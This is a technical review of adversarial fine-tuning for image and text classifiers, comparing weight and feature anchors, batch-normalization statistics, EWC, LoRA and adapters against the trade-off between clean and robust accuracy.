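# Anchoring adversarial fine-tuning to pretrained weights and normalization statistics

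## Adversarial fine-tuning, its cost in clean accuracy, and batch normalization

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts a pretrained neural network to a new task while training it to resist small, malicious changes to its inputs. Researchers test it mainly on image classification. The resulting network usually classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than a network fine-tuned in the normal way. Several research groups have tried to reduce this loss of accuracy with an anchor, which ties the fine-tuned network to the pretrained one. Some anchors hold the weights near their pretrained values. Others work on batch normalization, a type of layer that stores the typical mean and spread of the signals passing through it, and keep using the stored pretraining values alongside newly estimated ones. Other groups change the training procedure instead of anchoring the network.

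### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that the network gets wrong. An attacker can make one from a correctly classified photograph by changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice, chosen so that the predicted label changes. Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most eight steps.

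Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize that maximum. In practice, each training step first attacks the current batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

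Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial fine-tuning approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the image, or at a random point within the budget, and computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a fixed step in that direction, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on fine-tuning networks that are already robust, uses ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is a typical setting. Repeating the step adds computation, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ten-step adversarial fine-tuning takes about ten times as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

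To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That has held up reasonably well for training, but Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that it is too optimistic for evaluating a finished network. One fault is PGD's fixed step size, and the other is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to zero. PGD then stalls, and the network looks robust when it isn't.

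Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts as successful if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's logits. The third (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth (Square Attack) uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

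Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack within a stated budget. It is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget, and the choice of attack can matter a lot. On Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds, one adversarially fine-tuned network tested by Liu and colleagues scored 19.80% under PGD and 12.30% under AutoAttack with the same budget.

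### The trade with clean accuracy

The min-max objective has no term for unaltered images. Accuracy on those, clean accuracy, improves only as a by-product. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES that gives clean images a term of their own. In the form that Heuillet and colleagues use, it reads

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

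where $x'$ is the attacked version of x and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The first term asks for the right label on the clean image. The second asks for the same prediction, right or wrong, after the attack. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets the exchange rate between them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, raising β from 0.1 to 5 took clean accuracy from 91.31% down to 81.72% and robust accuracy from 26.53% up to 50.64%, under PGD with a budget of roughly 8/255.

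Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which losing clean accuracy is unavoidable if a classifier is to become more robust. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no errors on clean points, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker with budget ε can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, so it is more robust but useless. Photographs are not much like this, since moving each pixel by eight steps out of 255 does not turn a picture of a beagle into a picture of a basset hound. The toy case proves that a conflict between clean and robust accuracy can exist, but it does not show how much of the loss in a real experiment comes from the task and how much from the training.

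### Starting from a checkpoint

Fine-tuning begins with a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained on a large dataset, often ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The trainer replaces the old output layer, which is no use for the new task, with a classifier head that has randomly initialized weights and one output per new class, and keeps the rest of the network (the backbone). Plain adversarial fine-tuning updates the backbone and the head together on attacked images, without any anchor.

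A checkpoint is either standard, meaning it was trained in the ordinary way on clean images, or robust, meaning it was trained adversarially. Robust checkpoints take far more compute to produce.

"Clean accuracy" can mean accuracy on the pretraining task or on the downstream task, and a model that is worse on one can be better on the other. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The standard version scored 75.80% on ImageNet, and the one trained against attacks of 4/255 scored 63.86%. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the robust version scored higher, at 97.92% against 97.14% for the standard one. A third version, trained against attacks of 8/255, had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet (54.53%) and the highest on CIFAR-10 (98.01%). Low clean accuracy on the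 pretraining task therefore does not prove that a model's features are poor for the downstream task. Most of the literature on anchors is concerned with downstream accuracy.

CLIP-style models are an exception. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can classify images from the class names alone, without a new head or further training. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the unmodified model averages 62.03% accuracy on clean images from 14 datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce this accuracy, so for these models "keeping clean accuracy" means preserving an ability the checkpoint already had.

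In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned standard checkpoints of two transformer networks, Swin and ViT, on five downstream datasets (birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and general objects). They fine-tuned each network both normally and adversarially, at a range of perturbation budgets. At 4/255, plain adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points in every case. Even at 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by only one step, the drop reached 14 points in the worst case.

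In the most extreme results, the network failed to learn the task rather than trading clean accuracy for robustness. On the aircraft dataset, the standard Swin checkpoint ended at 7.70% clean accuracy and 4.80% robust accuracy at 4/255, while a robust Swin checkpoint fine-tuned with the same procedure and perturbation budget ended at 74.00% and 56.50%. The budget alone therefore did not cause the loss. (The two checkpoints came from different public collections, so their pretraining may differ in more than the use of attacks.) The gap was much smaller on the general objects of Caltech-256, an easier dataset, where the same checkpoints reached 79.97% and 82.64% clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues propose raising the budget gradually during training, without an anchor.

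### What batch normalization stores

Weights are only part of what a checkpoint contains. Many convolutional networks, ResNet-50 among them, also use batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster and more stable. Training proceeds in small batches of images, and the layer rescales each channel (the output of one learned filter) separately:

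$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\eta}}, \qquad z = \gamma\,\hat{x} + b$$

The layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation, with a tiny constant η to avoid division by zero. It then applies a scale γ and a shift b, because forcing every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 would restrict what the network can represent.

During training, μ and σ² are batch statistics, which the layer computes from the images in the current batch. If it did the same at test time, the prediction for one image would depend on the other images in its batch. The layer therefore keeps running statistics, which are moving averages of the batch means and variances, and uses those at test time. Gradient descent learns the scale and shift, known as the affine parameters, along with the network's other weights, but it does not update the running statistics.

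A penalty on the movement of the weights can cover γ and b, but it does not directly constrain the running statistics, which drift quickly. When Liu and colleagues re-estimated the statistics on the new task, they used batches of 128 images and an update rate of 0.1, so each batch replaced a tenth of the stored value. The 12,000 training images of Stanford Dogs make about 94 batches. At that rate, one pass through them reduces the pretraining value's share of the running statistics to 0.9⁹⁴, or about 0.005%, even if the weights are held close to their pretrained values.

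A network described as "frozen" may still have changing batch statistics. When Salman and colleagues trained only a new head on a pretrained network, they froze the network's weights but let its batch statistics change, according to a footnote in their appendix.

Plain adversarial fine-tuning uses batches of attacked images, so batch normalization's running statistics describe attacked images, but the network also uses them to normalize clean ones. Dual-statistics schemes often address this mismatch by keeping two sets of statistics over shared weights.

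Swin and ViT use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance separately for each input and stores neither, so an anchor on running statistics cannot be applied to them. However, the problem also occurs outside transformers. In the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50, which has batch normalization, reached only 8.40% clean accuracy on the aircraft images at 4/255, while a robust one reached 63.10%.

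### An anchor preserves only what the checkpoint has

The case for any anchor depends on what sits at the other end of it. Liu and colleagues ran plain adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255 from three starting points, with these results (clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under PGD, in percent):

| Starting point | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
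| Random weights | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
| Standard checkpoint | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust checkpoint | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

A standard checkpoint is clearly useful, but its features are suited to clean inputs. The tightest possible anchor freezes the backbone and trains only the head against attacks. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) did this with standard checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, and robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both. No head can repair features that an attacker can already manipulate. When Hua and colleagues instead fine-tuned robust checkpoints on clean images only, some robustness survived under every fine-tuning method they tried.

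The penalty's effect therefore depends on the checkpoint. Anchoring to a robust checkpoint keeps the network near features that work for both clean and attacked images, so it could in principle improve both clean and robust accuracy. A standard checkpoint has good clean features but almost no resistance to attack, so any gain in clean accuracy from anchoring to it is likely to come with some loss of robustness.

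Liu and colleagues called robust pretraining indispensable to downstream robustness, which looks too strong. Heuillet and colleagues compared 40 pretrained backbones on six datasets and found that checkpoints from ordinary supervised training often came out best after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of full fine-tuning. Robust checkpoints were clearly better when compute was limited. Part of the disagreement may arise because Heuillet and colleagues' measure is broader than robust accuracy at one perturbation budget and also covers clean images and everyday corruptions such as blur and snow.

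Practitioners often don't have this choice. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, nearly all the widely used models in public repositories are standard ones, so a practitioner will usually have to anchor the network to a checkpoint with no adversarial robustness.

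## Penalties on distance from the pretrained weights

Adversarial fine-tuning may reduce clean accuracy because it moves the weights too far from the pretrained checkpoint. Downstream datasets are often small. CUB-200, for example, has 5,994 training images of 200 bird species, or about 30 per species. A network cannot relearn everything it learned about natural images in pretraining from so few images. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the checkpoint, but its loss has no term that keeps the weights close to it.

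Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, gave two reasons why attacks should make this worse. Attacked inputs tend to lie outside the range of the pretraining data, so fitting them requires a larger change in the weights. Adversarial fine-tuning also often needs several times as many training steps, which gives the weights more time to move. When they adversarially fine-tuned a language model on film reviews, the distance between its weights and the pretrained checkpoint grew throughout training. The final distance was larger when they put more emphasis on robustness in a TRADES-style loss.

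Other work reports similar losses. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023), networks trained on a sequence of tasks lost accuracy on clean images from earlier tasks faster when the training was adversarial. In *LORE* (2025), the clean accuracy of CLIP's image encoder fell sharply during adversarial fine-tuning, especially at large perturbation budgets.

This evidence is all correlational. Emphasizing robustness more in training moves the weights farther from their pretrained values and lowers clean accuracy, but the distance could be a by-product of learning robust features rather than the cause of the lower accuracy. A direct test would keep the weights close to their pretrained values and check whether clean accuracy recovers.

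### Decay towards the checkpoint instead of zero

Most training already includes a penalty on the weights. Weight decay adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, so that each step shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. That is reasonable for a network that starts from random values, but in fine-tuning it pulls the weights away from the checkpoint. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed moving the target of the decay to the checkpoint. They called the penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". With an adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, the objective becomes

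$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\varphi) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^0\|_2^2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\varphi\|_2^2$$

where θ now stands for the backbone's weights only, $\theta^0$ for their pretrained values, and φ for the weights of the new head. The strength α sets how hard the penalty pulls. Suppose a weight has the value 0.5 in the checkpoint and the new task gives no reason to change it. Weight decay would gradually take it to 0, whereas L2-SP would leave it at 0.5.

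The head has a separate term because anchoring it to its random initial weights would only preserve noise. Li and colleagues apply ordinary weight decay to it, with κ = 0.01.

The tests of L2-SP used ordinary fine-tuning on clean images with ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Accuracy on Stanford Dogs was 81.4% with weight decay and 85.1% with L2-SP, and accuracy on a dataset of indoor scenes was 79.6% with weight decay and 84.2% with L2-SP. On Caltech-256, the gain over weight decay was 2.0 points with 30 training images per class and 1.1 points with 60, which fits the idea that an anchor matters most when data are scarce. L2-SP also preserved much more of the network's ImageNet accuracy, which fell by 4.7 points after fine-tuning on dogs, compared with 14.1 points with weight decay. The penalty added less than 1% to the computation per step.

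This is good evidence that drift can reduce accuracy and that a simple penalty can recover some of the loss. But pretraining and the downstream task both used clean images, so there was little conflict between the checkpoint and the new objective.

### Stiffer springs for some weights

L2-SP holds every backbone weight with equal force. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed for networks that learn tasks in sequence, gives each weight its own strength:

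$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

$F_i$ is weight i's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice it is the average squared gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to that weight, measured on the old task. Near a minimum it approximates the curvature of the old loss, so a large $F_i$ means that even a small change to weight i would noticeably raise that loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, stiffer for the weights that matter more to the old task. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) leaves the head unanchored when each task has its own, as L2-SP does with a new head.

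In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments, a network learned a series of tasks that each involved reading handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. An equal penalty on all weights protected the old task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. With EWC, the network learned the new task and still remembered the old one.

Li and colleagues found no real difference in downstream accuracy between L2-SP and its Fisher-weighted version, EWC (85.1% for both on Stanford Dogs, 86.4% for L2-SP and 86.0% for EWC on the larger Caltech-256 set). EWC was slightly better at preserving accuracy on the pretraining task. This makes sense, because $F_i$ measures importance to the pretraining task rather than the downstream one. EWC is therefore a more natural fit for CLIP-style models, which should retain their original abilities.

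Combining EWC with adversarial training requires no new components. *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2023) adds the EWC penalty to the cross-entropy loss on attacked images.

### An example with one weight

Take a network with a single weight w, whose checkpoint value is 0. Suppose the adversarial loss is lowest at w = 1 and has curvature h there, and set the penalty strength to 0.25. Training minimizes

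$$\frac{h}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{0.25}{2}\,w^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $w = h/(h+0.25)$. To see the effect on clean inputs, suppose also that the clean loss is $w^2/2$, so that the checkpoint is ideal for them. Without a penalty, w ends at 1 and the clean loss is 0.5.

| Curvature h | Final weight | Clean loss | Rise in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.476 | 0.003 |
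| 1 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The penalty barely limits how far a weight moves where the adversarial loss curves sharply, but keeps it much nearer the checkpoint where the loss is flat. Li and colleagues derive the same rule for a whole network with a quadratic loss. Along each principal direction of curvature, the solution is a weighted average, with weight $h/(h+\alpha)$ on the unpenalized optimum and $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ on the checkpoint, where $h$ is the curvature and $\alpha$ is the penalty strength.

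A distance penalty is therefore good at undoing weight changes that were barely needed for robustness. In the flat case, it removes over 90% of the clean loss for a small rise in adversarial loss. In the steep case, where the weight has to move to achieve robustness, the penalty has almost no benefit.

Plain fine-tuning also keeps weights somewhat close to the checkpoint along flat directions, because gradient descent moves slowly there. In the same example, if training starts at the checkpoint, takes small steps and stops when the learning rate times the number of steps equals 4, the weight reaches 1.00, 0.98 and 0.33 for the three curvatures without any penalty. Early stopping therefore acts as a weak anchor, and adding a penalty has less effect. Li and colleagues found that L2-SP still helped on top of early stopping in clean fine-tuning.

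### Why a weak penalty might cost almost nothing

A more general argument also gives reason for optimism. The gradient of the adversarial loss is zero at its minimum, so a small step away raises that loss only in proportion to the square of the step's length. The clean loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the same point, so the same step can lower it in proportion to the length itself.

Write $\theta_A$ for the weights that minimize the adversarial loss, H for the matrix of second derivatives there, $d=\theta_A-\theta^0$ for the drift, and g for the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta_A$. For a small strength α, the penalty moves the solution by about $-\alpha H^{-1}d$, and the two losses change by

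$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx -\alpha\, g^{\top}H^{-1}d, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, d^{\top}H^{-1}d$$

In the one-weight example with h = 1, the fall in clean loss is 201 times the rise in adversarial loss at α = 0.01, 21 times at α = 0.1, and 3 times at α = 1. A small penalty therefore lowers clean loss much more than it raises adversarial loss, but this advantage shrinks as the penalty grows.

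This needs $g^{\top}H^{-1}d$ to be positive, meaning that the penalty must move the weights in a direction that lowers the clean loss. A lower clean loss at the checkpoint does not guarantee this, because $H^{-1}$ amplifies the movement along the flattest directions, and the clean loss might rise along those.

The argument also applies to terms other than anchors. Adding a small amount ε of the clean loss itself, much as TRADES does, changes the clean loss by about $-\varepsilon\, g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, which is negative whenever g is not zero. On training loss alone, a clean term is therefore the safer choice. An anchor is justified only if the checkpoint retains useful information from the pretraining data that the small downstream dataset cannot supply.

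### Where the argument can fail

The pretrained weights may suit the new task poorly. In ordinary fine-tuning, *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet. Li and colleagues, however, saw gains even when they fine-tuned a network trained on scenes to recognize objects. Both results can hold if scene and object recognition are still fairly close tasks, but an anchor is clearly riskier on images unlike the pretraining data.

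Real losses are not quadratic, and the attack changes whenever the weights do. Training also often stops before it reaches a minimum. The adversarial loss then still has a nonzero gradient, so even a weak penalty can raise the loss in proportion to α.

Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how much the network's computation changes. With batch normalization, for example, halving every weight that feeds a normalized channel also halves the standard deviation the layer divides by, so the output stays the same (apart from the effect of the tiny constant η). L2-SP would penalize this harmless change, while a much smaller change in another direction might ruin the features.

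The results from Liu and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the drift view. Their method, TWINS, keeps using the pretraining normalization statistics while it trains the weights. It moved the weights away from the checkpoint faster than plain adversarial fine-tuning did, yet clean accuracy was 1.47 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 points higher on Caltech-256. TWINS changes more than the distance, so these results don't show that drift is harmless, but they do show that a network further from its checkpoint doesn't always have lower clean accuracy.

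Finally, the argument is about training loss, but the goal is accuracy on test images, and the anchor may do better there than the argument suggests. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. In Liu and colleagues' plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 31.38% and finished at 28.52%. If part of the late movement of the weights is overfitting, a penalty that prevents that movement could improve robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy.

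### Tests under attack

Direct tests of these penalties are scarce. The clearest is by Dong and colleagues, who studied text rather than images. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and judging how one sentence relates to another (SNLI), for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The attacker could replace words with near-synonyms. Dong and colleagues used two attacks on 1,000 test examples per task: Genetic, which evolves a population of altered sentences, and PWWS, which chooses substitutions by how much each word matters to the prediction.

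All the adversarial runs used the same base method and, on each task, the same weight on robustness. One variant added a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the pretrained weights, with λ = 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on SNLI. As written in the paper, the penalty uses the distance itself, not its square, so its total pull does not grow as the weights move away. Another variant used Mixout, which at each training step replaces each weight with its pretrained value with probability 0.6. The paper's own method, RIFT, encourages the fine-tuned model's features to retain information about the pretrained model's features, without constraining the weights directly.

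The table gives accuracy on clean text, under Genetic and under PWWS, in percent.

| Model and task | No anchor | Distance penalty | Mixout | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 79.4 / 75.7 / 72.9 | 78.4 / 75.2 / 72.6 | 79.3 / 76.3 / 73.2 | 80.5 / 77.5 / 74.3 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 87.1 / 82.6 / 79.9 | 85.9 / 81.2 / 78.9 | 87.1 / 82.6 / 80.6 | 87.9 / 83.5 / 81.1 |
| BERT, IMDB | 74.6 or 78.1 / 74.8 / 68.3 | 76.6 / 73.9 / 69.1 | 77.8 / 75.4 / 68.8 | 78.3 / 77.2 / 70.1 |

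On SNLI, the distance penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point with BERT and 1.2 points with RoBERTa, and slightly lowered robust accuracy under both attacks. Mixout left clean accuracy about the same. Both methods left it well below that of ordinary fine-tuning without attacks, which reached 89.2% with BERT and 91.3% with RoBERTa.

The result for BERT on IMDB is harder to interpret because Dong and colleagues give two clean accuracies for the run without an anchor. Their comparison of methods has 74.6%, but an ablation with identical robust scores has 78.1%. The higher figure looks more likely, since 74.6% would be slightly below the same model's accuracy under the Genetic attack. The distance penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points if 78.1% is right, but raised it by 2.0 if 74.6% is right. With RoBERTa on IMDB, clean accuracy was between 79.0% and 80.7% for the unanchored run and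 both weight anchors. For both models, the distance penalty lowered accuracy under Genetic by about a point and raised it under PWWS by about the same amount.

These differences are small, and many are close to the variation between runs, which has standard deviations of up to 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues also chose λ and the stopping point for the best robust accuracy, so the experiment does not test a penalty tuned for clean accuracy. Their search over λ was probably coarse, because setting λ to zero removes the anchor, and a fine enough search should not have ended up clearly below the run without an anchor on SNLI.

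RIFT's results are more encouraging. It improved clean accuracy on SNLI by 1.1 and 0.8 points and raised robust accuracy in every comparison. This supports part of the drift view. Retaining what the pretrained model knew seems to help, but keeping the weights close is not a reliable way to retain it.

EWC did better in a narrower test. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (2024) repeatedly retrained a spam filter on perturbed messages. With EWC, accuracy on the original messages stayed almost constant (99.55% before, 99.57% by the second round) and varied less than with plain fine-tuning. But these were the filter's own training messages, and the task never changed. The result shows that EWC can serve its purpose of protecting an old ability during adversarial training, but it gives little evidence about clean accuracy on a new task.

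### Anchoring features instead of weights

The closest experiments on image classifiers penalize distance between features, the outputs of the backbone, rather than weights. Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50 while penalizing the distance between its features and the checkpoint's features on the same attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this improved neither clean nor robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, it slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspected that the penalty was too strong, although they had tuned its strength for the best robust accuracy.

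They also varied ordinary weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01 in plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed between 89.77% and 90.28%, but robust accuracy ranged from 44.67% to 48.46% with no clear trend. An L2-SP experiment would therefore need a carefully tuned weight-decay baseline. Otherwise, an apparent gain in robustness could come from the tuning alone.

When fine-tuning uses clean images, a feature penalty can have the opposite effect, trading clean accuracy for robustness. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on clean CIFAR-10 images. With almost no penalty, it reached 89.07% clean accuracy and 0.61% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Strengthening the penalty step by step lowered clean accuracy to 73.39% and raised robust accuracy to 18.62%.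 The penalty restored robustness because the pretrained network was already robust and the fine-tuning objective included no other term for robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues also found a case where a weak anchor improved both clean and robust accuracy. They fine-tuned the same robust network on clean images from CIFAR-100. At a penalty strength of 0.0001, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38% and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. The first-order argument gives reason to expect such settings, though here the checkpoint had already learned the exact task.

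Recent work on CLIP also anchors outputs or features. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* penalizes departures from the original model in both. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) penalizes the ℓ2 distance between the two models' features on attacked images. Dong and colleagues had deliberately avoided giving attacked inputs to the pretrained model. They gave it only clean text, arguing that attacked text may fall outside what it can represent sensibly. The same concern applies to any standard checkpoint. Feature penalties also don't guarantee a good trade-off between clean and robust accuracy; *LORE* reports a poor one from simply adding a regularization term.

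Experiments on CLIP also give a reason to doubt that the penalty should be equally strong on all weights. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared standard CLIP with two adversarially fine-tuned versions and found that their internal representations differed clearly from the standard model's, starting in the earliest layers. When the standard model's layers were progressively replaced with those of a robust version, most of the robustness came from the embedding layer and the first attention block. L2-SP would penalize changes to these layers as strongly as changes in later layers that contribute little. A weaker penalty on the early layers and a stronger one on the later layers might preserve more clean accuracy for the same robustness. That would reverse a common practice in ordinary fine-tuning of freezing the first layers because their features are the most general.

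## Freezing, small trainable modules and weight interpolation

A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights can have a different strength for each weight. Freezing part of a network is equivalent to using infinite strength for the frozen weights, which keeps them at their pretrained values, and zero strength for the rest. There is no strength to tune, but the trainer has to choose which weights to freeze, and nothing limits how far the others move.

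Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the directions in which the weights can move. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W^0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W^0 + s\,BA$$

B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scale. Training updates only A and B. An attention matrix in ViT-B, a common size of ViT, has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. With r = 16, A and B together have about 25,000. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the checkpoint. But the entries of A and B can grow without limit, so LoRA does not restrict the distance from the checkpoint.

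Weight interpolation happens after training. It moves the finished weights part of the way back to the checkpoint.

### Six fine-tuning methods and two kinds of checkpoint

Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B in six ways. Besides full fine-tuning and head-only training, they tried four methods that train the head and a little more:

- Bias-only tuning updates the constants that layers add to their outputs.
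- LoRA adds low-rank updates to two of the matrices in each attention layer.
- Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into every layer.
- Prompt tuning adds ten trainable vectors to the input of every attention layer.

The robust checkpoints came from adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. Fine-tuning and testing both used 8/255.

Averaged over CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, full fine-tuning of the robust ViT gave 80.17% clean accuracy and 44.15% under PGD. Bias-only tuning gave 82.69% and 50.07%, and LoRA gave 82.63% and 50.72%, so both methods improved clean and robust accuracy over full fine-tuning. The table shows each dataset separately and adds the standard ViT checkpoint (clean accuracy first, then accuracy under PGD, in percent).

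| Method | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, Caltech-256 | Standard, CIFAR-10 | Standard, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.32 / 51.62 | 71.01 / 36.68 | 87.91 / 50.45 | 52.82 / 25.91 |
| Adapters | 88.17 / 52.63 | 78.11 / 46.51 | 64.19 / 29.13 | 46.24 / 10.94 |
| LoRA | 90.03 / 56.28 | 75.22 / 45.16 | 82.42 / 47.68 | 1.01 / 1.07 |
| Bias-only | 88.29 / 52.94 | 77.09 / 47.19 | 56.30 / 31.19 | 41.07 / 16.07 |
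| Prompts | 88.64 / 54.25 | 75.54 / 46.79 | 68.61 / 31.40 | 36.94 / 9.89 |
| Head-only | 84.42 / 35.81 | 79.35 / 48.22 | 52.99 / 0.21 | 53.80 / 0.50 |

From the robust checkpoint, nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy came from Caltech-256. On CIFAR-10, only LoRA beat full fine-tuning on clean images, and by less than a point. With Swin, lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 cancelled the gain on Caltech-256, leaving an average of 84.88% for bias-only tuning against 85.19% for full fine-tuning. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Hua and colleagues trained on 57 per class from Caltech-256. As with L2-SP, limiting the trainable parameters seems to help most when data are scarce.

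*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) makes a similar comparison on five datasets, also starting from robust ViT and Swin checkpoints. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, adapters gave higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning in all ten combinations of network and dataset, and higher robust accuracy in seven. On Caltech-256 with Swin, adapters reached 83.18% clean accuracy and 57.78% robust accuracy, compared with 76.33% and 50.24% for full fine-tuning. Each run's results come from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on test images, so overfitting late in training does not fully explain the adapters' advantage.

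Other results are less favourable. Bias-only tuning of Swin on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and robust accuracy by 7.4. At 4/255, adapters lowered Swin's clean accuracy on a flower dataset by 1.8 points. In Hua and colleagues' experiments on CUB-200, Swin reached 59.67% clean accuracy with adapters, compared with 70.83% with full fine-tuning.

In Zhao and Bagchi's experiments, the largest gains were on Stanford Dogs, where training only Swin's head raised clean accuracy from 65.28% to 88.02%. This dataset is a special case because its photographs come from ImageNet, whose classes include dog breeds, so the checkpoint had already learned most of the task.

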